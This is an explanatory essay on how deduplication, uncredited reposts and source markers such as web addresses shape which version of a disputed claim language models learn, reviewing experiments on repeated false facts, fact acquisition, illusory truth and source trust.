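Penedo and colleagues turned these removal rates into weights from 1 to 10 for repeating the surviving documents. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, any size with an above-average rate gets 1, and the others fall in between. For example, if the filters remove 40% of all documents but only 20% from the size with the lowest rate, a size with a 30% removal rate gets a weight of about 5 or 6.

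To test each step, the team trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. In the table, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The last column covers only general-knowledge questions.

| Language | With copies | Copies removed | Then filtered | Then reweighted | Knowledge, filtered → reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 28.7 → 29.0 |
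| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 10.9 → 10.9 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 7.8 → 8.3 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 9.0 → 8.2 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 5.1 → 5.6 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 14.7 → 14.6 |

Removing copies had mixed effects, from a gain of 1.5 points in Russian to a loss of 0.3 in French. Reweighting improved the overall score in all six languages, most in Chinese, where it added 1.8 points. The Chinese gain came mainly from tests of language understanding and common-sense reasoning. Scores on knowledge questions did not change in Chinese and hardly changed elsewhere. A moderate number of copies may therefore be a better sign that a text is readable than that it contains useful facts, although models this small learn few facts from any corpus.

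For an individual claim, the weights can reverse the effect of deduplication. It reduces the six reposts of Lin's article to one document, leaving three pages with the wrong date and one with the right date, 1931. If clusters of six get the highest weight and single pages the lowest, the article appears ten times in the training data and the other three pages once each. If probability follows the ratio of counts, the probability of 1931 rises from 0.25 to 0.77. The weighting helps here only because the copied article is correct, and a false story with six reposts would gain just as much.

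### Old copies and a model's knowledge date

Surviving copies also affect how up to date a model is. Developers usually publish a cut-off date, after which they collected no more text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that the knowledge in many open models of the time was older than that date suggested. They measured how well each model predicted successive monthly versions of Wikipedia articles, and took the month it predicted best as its effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

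The researchers then searched the models' training data and found two causes. New Common Crawl releases contained a good deal of old text, and deduplication had left many outdated versions of the same articles in place. For example, if editors change 50 evenly spaced words in a 1,000-word article, the old and new versions have a similarity of 0.6 under the MinHash formula, and both will usually survive. After several rounds of editing, a corpus may contain many old versions and only one current one.

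Keeping the most recently crawled copy should reduce this problem, but a recently crawled page can contain old text. A website may still display a Wikipedia article that it copied in 2019. If the crawler visits that site a day after it visits Wikipedia, and the two versions are similar enough to match, the rule will keep the outdated one. Giving more weight to pages that have been online for years, as *K2-V2* recommends, could also make a model's knowledge older.

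*Dated Data* tested English text, but articles from closed platforms can have the same problem. If Lin corrects her article in the app, the six reposts will probably keep the mistake. The crawler cannot read the corrected version, so even a recent crawl will find only copies with the mistake.

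## How repeated claims become a model's answers

The documents left after deduplication determine how often each version of a disputed claim appears in a model's training data. A version that many websites copied can appear more often than a better-supported one, and training then raises the probability the model assigns to it. The size of the increase depends on what the model has already learned, whether the errors are consistent with one another, and whether the copies use the same words.

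### A toy count

Suppose that Heron Bridge becomes famous. An article gives the plaque's wrong date, 1928, and spreads to 300 web pages, of which 260 reprint it almost word for word and 40 reword it. Thirty other writers have each looked up the opening in the archive, and they give the right date, 1931, in their own words. The false share of all these statements depends on how many copies the corpus builders catch:

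| Copies removed | Statements of 1928 | Statements of 1931 | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| Reprints, within each of 32 parts of the corpus | 72 | 30 | 71% |
| Reprints, across the whole corpus | 41 | 30 | 58% |
| Reprints and rewrites | 1 | 30 | 3% |

Ordinary deduplication misses most thorough rewrites, so about 58% of the remaining documents would still give the false date. That share would be 71% if the software compared documents only within separate parts of the corpus, as it did for Olmo 3. The software would have to catch 11 of the 40 rewrites for the two dates to appear equally often.

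These percentages are calculated, not measured from any corpus or model. Even if a model's probabilities matched the counts exactly, the share of wrong answers would depend on how the software picks an answer. With a false share of 58%, software that picks at random according to probability would give 1928 in 58% of cases, while software that always picks the most likely answer would give it every time. The second kind would switch to the other answer if the false share fell from 51% to 49%.

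Outsiders can rarely count the copies in a commercial model's corpus, but they may be able to estimate frequencies from a model whose internal numbers they can read. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) fitted a predictor to one open model, OLMo, and used it to estimate how often pairs of terms, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles", occurred in the training text of another, GPT-J. The predictor worked about as well on GPT-J as on OLMo. For Heron Bridge, such an estimate would show how often the name occurs with 1928, but not how many of the writers had checked the date.

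### Training on true and false versions

In *Layer of Truth* (2026), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka measured how a model's answers change as the false share of its training text rises. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on texts about 52 established facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. The texts imitated news, encyclopaedia entries, forum posts and other styles, so the false texts were more like rewritten reposts than identical copies.

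| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show a figure that high only at 90% and above.

In the toy count, the false share is 91% before deduplication and 58% afterwards. If the same relationship held, deduplication would cut the false answers from more than half to perhaps a third or somewhat more. This is a loose comparison, because the training text of Churina and colleagues contained only these 52 facts, while a real corpus contains a few hundred statements about a bridge among billions of other documents. The Qwen models had also learned most of the true answers beforehand, which probably explains why an even mixture produced only about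 30% false answers. A model trained on both dates of Heron Bridge for the first time would not already have learned the true one.

Another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version, and this share changed little as the amount of false text increased. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answers replaced the true ones instead of making the models less certain. Their evidence for this is not strong, because a model can give almost equal probability to the cheetah and the tiger and still name one of them every time. Pham and colleagues tracked the probabilities directly and found that training on two conflicting versions made a model's prediction uncertain.

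A model's preferences tended to stay nearly constant for long stretches of training, and then many reversed within a short interval. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps of four short texts each, or roughly 77 false statements per fact. Some of the abruptness comes from how the team measured preference, because the preferred answer switches when the two probabilities cross, even if both have been changing smoothly.

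However, separate evidence suggests that real thresholds exist. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and found that a model may not learn a fact at all if the fact is too rare or the model too small. According to the paper, the effect should be less visible in ordinary corpora, where facts differ in difficulty, but should still apply to each fact separately. A widely copied error could then pass the threshold while a true statement with few sources stays below it.

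In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, answers about concrete, common facts shifted the most, while answers about specialised facts and those tied to a particular time shifted less. Scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test for common misconceptions, hardly moved, so a developer who relied on it could have missed the change. Scores on HellaSwag, a standard test of common-sense reasoning, fell sharply, but far less when the team trained on text without the false claims.

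Early in training, the models could also argue for their false answers, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repeated phrases. The narrow, repetitive training text may have caused this breakdown. If so, models trained on a full corpus may not break down in the same way.

The false answers only partly carried over to another language. After the training in English, the team asked the same questions in Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both languages, but the English answers moved towards the false version, while more of the Russian answers matched neither the correct version nor the false one. A false claim that is common in Chinese text might therefore make a model's answers in Persian or English less accurate without appearing in them. The test covered only one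 pair of languages, but the result agrees with Oji and colleagues' finding that most true facts did not transfer from English to Persian.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

If two versions of a claim are equally common in the training text, frequency alone does not favour either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training still favours the correct one. The main experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the experiment, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

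Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, and this exaggerates the preference for the truth. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies gives half its probability to the correct answer and, if it cannot predict which error will appear, divides the other half among the 12. Each wrong answer then gets about 4%, so the correct one wins easily. Krestnikov avoids this by adding up all the wrong answers:

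share of the correct answer = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P for every possible wrong answer)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

When the errors in its training text were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer a probability of 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the probability was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two answers had the same length, so the model showed no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no preference in either case, but they also assigned some probability to answers that never occurred in their training text, which lowers their scores. In a similar experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's probability was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against the false rule. Larger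 models were no better at rejecting a consistent error.

Agreement among the errors mattered even more when they outnumbered the correct answers:

- When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false answer more probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it did so in 90%.
- When each correct solution had four different random errors against it, which also makes 80%, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer more probability than a given error in 76% of comparisons.

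The second result partly reflects the bias of comparing single answers, but that bias matters to users, who usually see only the most likely answer. Krestnikov's fuller measure also supports the result. The correct answer received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that simple counting would have given it.

A reposted error resembles the consistent case because every copy gives the same wrong answer. If 300 people had each made their own mistake about Heron Bridge, their answers would have been scattered across dates such as 1927, 1929 and 1938. With copying, all 300 statements give 1928, just as many outlets repeat the same claims when they print one scripted official article. After ordinary deduplication, the false share in the toy count is still 58%, close to the 60% at which the consistent rule won most comparisons.

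A reposted date only partly resembles a false rule, because the rule gives a new wrong answer to each problem, while the date is a single thing to memorise. In an experiment closer to reposting, Krestnikov replaced names in English Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, and trained models on an equal mix of altered and unaltered text. When tested on true and altered versions of new paragraphs, the models gave the true version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of cases.

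However, consistent errors do not always persist. One false rule made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer then got 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

Results from synthetic mathematics may not carry over to dates and names. A model that has learned arithmetic can predict a correct solution from the problem, but not a random error. Nothing in the name "Heron Bridge" implies 1931, so the true date may lack even the modest advantage that correct solutions had over random errors. But real text contains clues that the experiment excluded, such as a newspaper report that workers were still building the bridge in 1930. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models and has withdrawn an earlier explanation that models favor the truth because it is easier to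 compress. Two experiments designed to support that explanation mainly reflected the bias of comparing single answers.

An error that appears on hundreds of pages is likely to sound true, and longer training does not reliably correct it either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, instead of steadily improving.

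### Identical copies and rewritten copies

A model may learn much more from a new wording of a claim than from another identical copy, but a simple count gives both the same weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including birth date, university and employer. They trained models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and asked them about the other half.

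With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Making the model larger or repeating each biography more than 1,000 times did not solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

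To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested when in a biography a simple program could read a fact from the model's internal state. If the model had trained on a single wording, the program could identify the employer only about 2% of the time when the model had read just the name, but almost always when the employer was about to appear. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, not to the person. If the model had trained on varied biographies, the program could identify nearly every fact from the name alone. A question normally contains the name but not the surrounding sentences, so only a link to the name helps the model answer it.

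Sentence order mattered as well as wording. Five rewordings in the same order raised accuracy to 41%, while five reorderings of the same sentences raised it to 70%. Adding a French translation raised it to about 40%. A rewritten repost usually changes the words but keeps the original order, so it is most like the five rewordings. The 30 writers who checked the archive would differ in both wording and order, so a model may learn more from each of their statements than from each of the 40 rewrites. Nobody seems to have tested this with real reposts.

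Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, reached a milder conclusion about identical copies. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, once every 100 training steps. Others appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared only once.

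Every appearance raised the probability of the fact, which then fell again while the model trained on other text. The loss followed a simple formula:

share of the gain lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

A model therefore loses about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies produced larger gains at first, even when the test sentence was worded differently, but those gains usually faded faster. In the 7-billion-parameter model midway through its training, the rate of loss, a, for sentences tested in their exact wording was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after rewordings. By the end of the experiment, the overall gains from both methods were similar.

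Chang and colleagues suggest that if the gap between appearances of a fact is too long, a model loses what it gained from each appearance before the next one, and more training of the same kind does not help. The maximum gap depends on the training settings, and their estimates of it come from invented facts. Before deduplication, the false date in the toy count appears ten times as often as the true one, so it is more likely to recur within the maximum gap. After deduplication, it appears only about 1.4 times as often, so both dates may appear often enough to be learned, or neither may.

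Identical copies did little to improve question answering in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, but they substantially raised the probabilities that Chang and colleagues measured. Chang and colleagues' test was easier, since completing a reworded sentence with a known ending is easier than answering a question. Their model, OLMo, had also already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also helped a model answer questions about people with only one biography, which suggests that ordinary web text would make identical copies more useful. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) observes that findings in this field often conflict because the studies use different models and corpora.

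*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this reading. A model whose training text contained facts only as plain statements almost never produced them in other formats. The rate was 0% in a list and 2.4% after a statement ending in a colon. When 5% of the facts appeared in the formats in which people request them, the rates for the other facts rose to 38% and 72%. Rewording the same 5% as further plain statements gave only 0.3% and 6.2%. Models thus seem able to learn retrieval from a small amount of suitable text about other subjects. Most large corpora contain plenty of lists and questions, even if sites such as Zhihu restrict crawlers, so a model could probably answer questions about a claim it had seen only in identical reposts.

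A model may be able to state a claim without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One group of models saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats. Another saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The team then asked the models questions such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

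After identical repetition, the models often recited the fact without answering the question. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted a correct recital than when graders required the right conclusion. After varied training, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. More identical repetition did not consistently improve the models' use of a fact. A model that has learned a false date from identical copies may therefore repeat it when someone asks about the bridge directly, but the date may have less effect when someone asks whether the bridge is older than the nearby railway.

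The same experiment suggests that repeating identical statements can also make a model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. The team taught models 20 facts one after another, then asked about the first 19. Models that had seen repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those that had seen varied examples. In a further test, recall of an earlier fact depended almost entirely on how the later facts were worded. Models answered 44% to 48% of questions about the earlier fact correctly after learning ten more facts with varied wording, but only 8% to 9% after ten with repeated wording. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the gain in the statement's likelihood.

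O'Neill and colleagues trained on one fact at a time with no other text in between, whereas pretraining mixes many subjects. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to the effect of reposts in a full corpus, but they are another reason to remove identical copies.

### Repeated statements in a prompt

Repetition can also influence a model after training. A chatbot with a search tool adds the pages it finds to its prompt, the text it reads before it answers, and several of those pages may be reposts of one article. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists have known about this "illusory truth effect" since 1977. They usually attribute it to familiar statements being easier to process, which people take as a sign of truth.

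Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, first tested whether a language model rates statements as truer after earlier exposure to them, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 alongside 1,000 people. They put the earlier statements in the same prompt as the later ratings because the model kept no memory between prompts. They also considered adding the statements to its training, but judged that this would be more like testing facts learned at school. Earlier exposure raised both the people's and the model's ratings of how true the statements were, but not of how interesting, important or cheerful they were.

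The effect does not hold for every model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four newer models act as users of a social network. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

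| Model | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Gemma was the only model in which repetition had a large effect that was stronger for truth than for the other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, and importance rose more than truth, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute its result to general familiarity. A user who asked Qwen whether a claim was true would still get a more favourable answer after the repetition. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and slightly lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were.

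The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it cannot show how much a single appearance would have changed the ratings. The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings about as strongly as the statement itself did. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment also does not show the effect of copies in a pretraining corpus, where repetition changes the model's parameters instead of its input.

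Developers can reduce the effect of repeated claims in a prompt by telling the model to consider the repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) set a repeated social-media post against an official register and found that such instructions weakened the effect without removing it.

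## What models learn about sources when credit is missing

The number of copies of a claim would matter less if a model learned more from careful sources than from careless ones. Thirty writers who checked an archive could then outweigh 300 pages that repeat a plaque. Training can produce this difference, at least on a small scale, but only if each text keeps a source marker, such as an author's name or a web address, and the rest of the corpus shows which markers usually accompany true statements. Reposting without credit interferes with both conditions.

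### How a source could gain weight

Suppose that all of Lin Yue's articles carry her name, and all the articles on a careless website carry the website's name. Lin's dates for other bridges also appear in encyclopaedias, school tests and local histories elsewhere in the corpus, while the website's dates often conflict with them. Learning Lin's dates helps a model predict those other texts, so training strengthens the model's use of text that carries her name. Text that carries the website's name does not help in this way. A new article by Lin that dates Heron Bridge to 1931 may then change the model's answers more than a new article on the website would.

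This works without anyone labeling Lin as reliable. But training compares her statements only with other text, not with the archive, so the model gives more weight to a source that agrees with the rest of the corpus, even when the corpus is wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with an alias, a random string of letters. The training text contained definitions, which linked an alias to a person ("xyz is Cleopatra"), and questions with answers about the aliases ("What did xyz do? Queen"). Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which represented different sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed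 with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

In a second stage, the team trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had, but the model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions of the experiment. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference could only have come from the first stage. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

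Several variations bear on web text:

- When each tag came with as many wrong definitions as right ones, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its few wrong definitions more than the other tag's few right ones, so a good record can also help an error spread.
- When the tag came after the definition instead of before it, the effect weakened or vanished. A credit at the foot of an article may therefore do less than a byline at the top, although these definitions were only a few words long.
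- On direct questions about who an alias was, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. The team could not explain this result, which disappeared when it combined the two training stages. It gives no sign that a model discounts unfamiliar sources.

A model may also learn more from a source without remembering which source it was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple program to read the model's internal state as it answered a question about an alias, and to identify which tag the definition had carried. With the usual word order, the program failed. A model might therefore learn a date mainly because it came from Lin and still be unable to name her as the source.

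Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much larger effect in an easier task. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. They trained GPT-3 on all of this and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

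| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed TechNews in more than nine out of ten answers even when TechNews matched only three-quarters of the unattributed descriptions. However, the model just had to recall a description in these tests. Early tests in which it had to behave like the chatbot that the better source described were inconclusive.

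The unattributed descriptions were the evidence of which outlet was reliable. Uncredited reposts could play the same role on the web. If many sites copy an outlet and delete its name, the corpus will contain a lot of text that agrees with the outlet and appears independent of it. The opposite could happen to a careful writer who corrects a popular mistake. In the toy count for Heron Bridge, only 42% of the statements left after deduplication give Lin's date, 1931, so it would count slightly against her. One such fact would hardly matter to a writer with a long record, but it could matter to someone who specialises in correcting errors. No experiment seems to have tested either effect with real reposts.

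### Training with web addresses

Many corpora keep a page's web address even when the text has lost its byline. A builder can put that address in front of each document with almost no extra work. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org comes before each document. The model reads the name but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents appear alone so that the finished model also works without an address.

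A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens of English, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with a third less text. The gains appeared in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and in three corpora, though the team had the resources for only one training run per setting. The final stage without addresses was essential, because when every document in training had an address, the average fell to 50.3% on test questions that had none.

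The improvement did not depend on what the domain names meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed random string for each site, the average was still 56.7%. Short topic labels written by another model worked almost as well, while using only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", gave about half the gain. They conclude that the addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, as in the experiment with tags, or may organise the text better without any measure of quality, but the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

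On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, MeCo scored 38.5% and ordinary training 35.2%. An ordinary model trained on more text reached 37.8%, and both figures come from single runs, so MeCo's higher score may not reflect better judgement of sources.

Including a web address in the prompt can also influence the trained model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently linked the sites with different kinds of text. But a trivia site contains many short questions with short answers, so the increase may come from the familiar format, not from the site's accuracy.

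Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested a similar method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the full address of each page and mixed documents with and without addresses throughout training, in a ratio of nine to one. After 60 billion tokens, the model matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question followed five solved examples. At the end of training, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8% with the examples and 46.9% without them, while the ordinary model scored 46.7% in both cases.

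Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's two-stage schedule and found no improvement over ordinary training, perhaps because they used a different corpus and different test software. Both studies found that web addresses help, but how much they help depends on the details of the setup.

### Why short questions can be a problem

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the difference between long and short prompts. When the prompt has no source marker, a model's prediction combines two estimates:

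P(continuation | prompt) = sum over all sources of P(source | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, source)

The first term is a guess about what kind of source the text comes from, and the second is a prediction of what such a source would write next. Suppose archive-based articles give 1931 with a probability of 0.9 and tourist pages give it with a probability of 0.2. If the prompt is equally typical of both, the combined probability of 1931 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the prompt includes a file number and the model puts the chance of an archive-based article at 0.9, the probability rises to 0.83.

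Training with markers makes the second estimate easier to learn because the marker always identifies the source, but for the same reason it gives the model less practice at the first. Higuchi and colleagues tested this with artificial languages. Each sequence of symbols followed a grammar with five levels, and each level had two possible sets of rules, for 32 combinations in all. For some models, half of the training sequences had labels that identified the rules. All the models then completed new sequences without labels. The table shows how often the results were grammatical.

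| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Models trained with labels failed almost completely when the prompt had only five symbols. With longer prompts, labels for three levels helped a little, and labels for all five levels made no clear difference. Real web text is far less strict than these grammars, and the losses are much smaller there. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiment, the addresses no longer helped on questions without examples, but they did not lower the average score.

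Most people ask chatbots short questions, such as "When did Heron Bridge open?" The question doesn't show whether the answer should come from an archive or a tourist page, so a model trained with addresses may gain little from them in such cases. Higuchi and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration between models trained with and without labels when the test text had no labels.

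### Which information helps

Quality scores and topic labels did not help in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, but both were coarse. The scores had only three levels, and the labels put each page into one of 576 combinations of topic and format. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same type of model, made both more detailed and also tested the parts of a URL separately. The averages below are for nine tests with five solved examples.

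| Text before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Only the part after the domain name | 46.9% |
| "https://" only | 46.6% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% |
| More precise quality score | 47.3% |
| One of 576 topic and format labels | 46.7% |
| Freely worded topic and format | 47.3% |

The domain name supplied about half the gain from a full address. The rest of an address often summarises the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", so part of the benefit comes from knowing the topic rather than the source. Adding the precise quality score to the address brought no further improvement by the end of training.

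Addresses also helped the model tell writers apart. The team took 2,157 articles by 13 writers at the Guardian, a British newspaper, and trained small programs to identify the writer from a model's internal state. The programs did best with models whose training had included addresses or detailed topics. So a model might partly recognise an author by style when the byline is gone. That could help when an article by a writer whose work is common in the corpus is reposted word for word, but rewriting the article would remove much of the style.

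Placing the address after the document makes the model predict where a text came from, which is closer to what naming a source requires. *Beyond URLs* found that this hardly raised the average (46.8%), and did not test whether the model could name the right site. The paper cites separate work in which Khalifa and colleagues added identifying numbers to documents in a short extra stage of training so that a model could cite the document behind an answer. But that method can only identify the copy in the corpus, not an original that no crawler collected.

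These experiments measure how much text a model needs to reach a given score, or how well it continues a text. They do not test which site a model follows when a reliable one and an unreliable one disagree. A gain of one percentage point on a set of standard tests is therefore weak evidence that training with web addresses teaches a model which sources are accurate.

### What a repost's address identifies

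A repost's address identifies the site that copied the article, not the person who wrote it. Lin's article therefore gets the address of whichever repost survives deduplication. If that site also publishes invented celebrity news, her research and the invented news both carry the site's address. Her good work also improves the site's record, which may make a model more likely to treat the site's next false story as reliable.

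Suppose a site copies articles without credit, taking half from careful writers who are right 95% of the time and half from careless ones who are right 55% of the time. The site is then right 75% of the time. A model given the writers' names could learn to separate the two groups, but with only the site's address it would have to treat every article as 75% likely to be right. If all copying sites draw on the same mixture of writers, their addresses don't help a model tell which claims are true, as in the experiment where each tag was right half the time.

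Adding web addresses to training text could still improve benchmark scores when credit is missing. In MeCo, random strings worked as well as real domain names, so addresses can help a model organise text even if they carry no information about accuracy. Someone building a Chinese corpus might therefore see the usual improvement and wrongly conclude that the model had learned which sites to rely on.

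Domain names identify sources only crudely, even when nothing has been copied. WeChat's public accounts all share one domain, as do the many writers on platforms such as Baijiahao. If crawlers could collect these articles, the domain name alone would not distinguish a historian from a writer who rewords other people's work. The full address would distinguish individual pages, but it usually shows little about who wrote them. An account name would be more useful, if the text extraction software kept it.

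Missing addresses seem to do less damage than misleading ones might. In one version of MeCo, Gao and colleagues kept domain names for only the 0.2% of sites with the most documents, which supplied 42% of the text, and marked all other pages "unknown". The model lost less than half a point of its one-point gain. The experiment tested training efficiency, so it cannot show how the missing names affected the model's use of particular claims.

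Researchers could measure the harm from wrong markers by labeling some training documents with other sites' addresses, as reposting does, and then asking the model about facts on which the sites disagree. In the closest result, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often a tag came with correct definitions and found that its influence shrank as it became less informative. The random strings in MeCo are a different case because pages from the same site still shared a marker.

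### How finished models treat sources

Commercial models often receive source information after training, when a search tool adds web pages and their addresses to the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models use this information. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to 4chan, a fan-fiction site and rambling texts with no known source. Each document came with a real or supposed address, and the prompt told the tested model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

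The table shows the results for texts with no known source. In the first test, such a text was the only document that answered the question, and the correct response was "I don't know." In the second, a Britannica article gave a different figure. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from both documents.

| Model | Failed to abstain when the text was the only source | Failed to give Britannica's figure | Included the text's claim in a summary |
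|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 99.7% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 100% | 2% | 42% |

The models did much better when they could compare the text with an encyclopaedia than when they had only the text. This matters for facts that first appear on closed platforms, because the open web may contain only one uncredited version. The last three models in the table, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did best in the second test. Writing out reasoning did not always help in the summaries. Gemini's reasoning about one fan-fiction document began with a warning that it was not a factual source, but the summary still included a grant programme mentioned only in that document.

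The first test is demanding because a model passes only if it abstains. An answer with a warning counts as a failure, just as plain repetition does, though a user might reasonably prefer that answer to none. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

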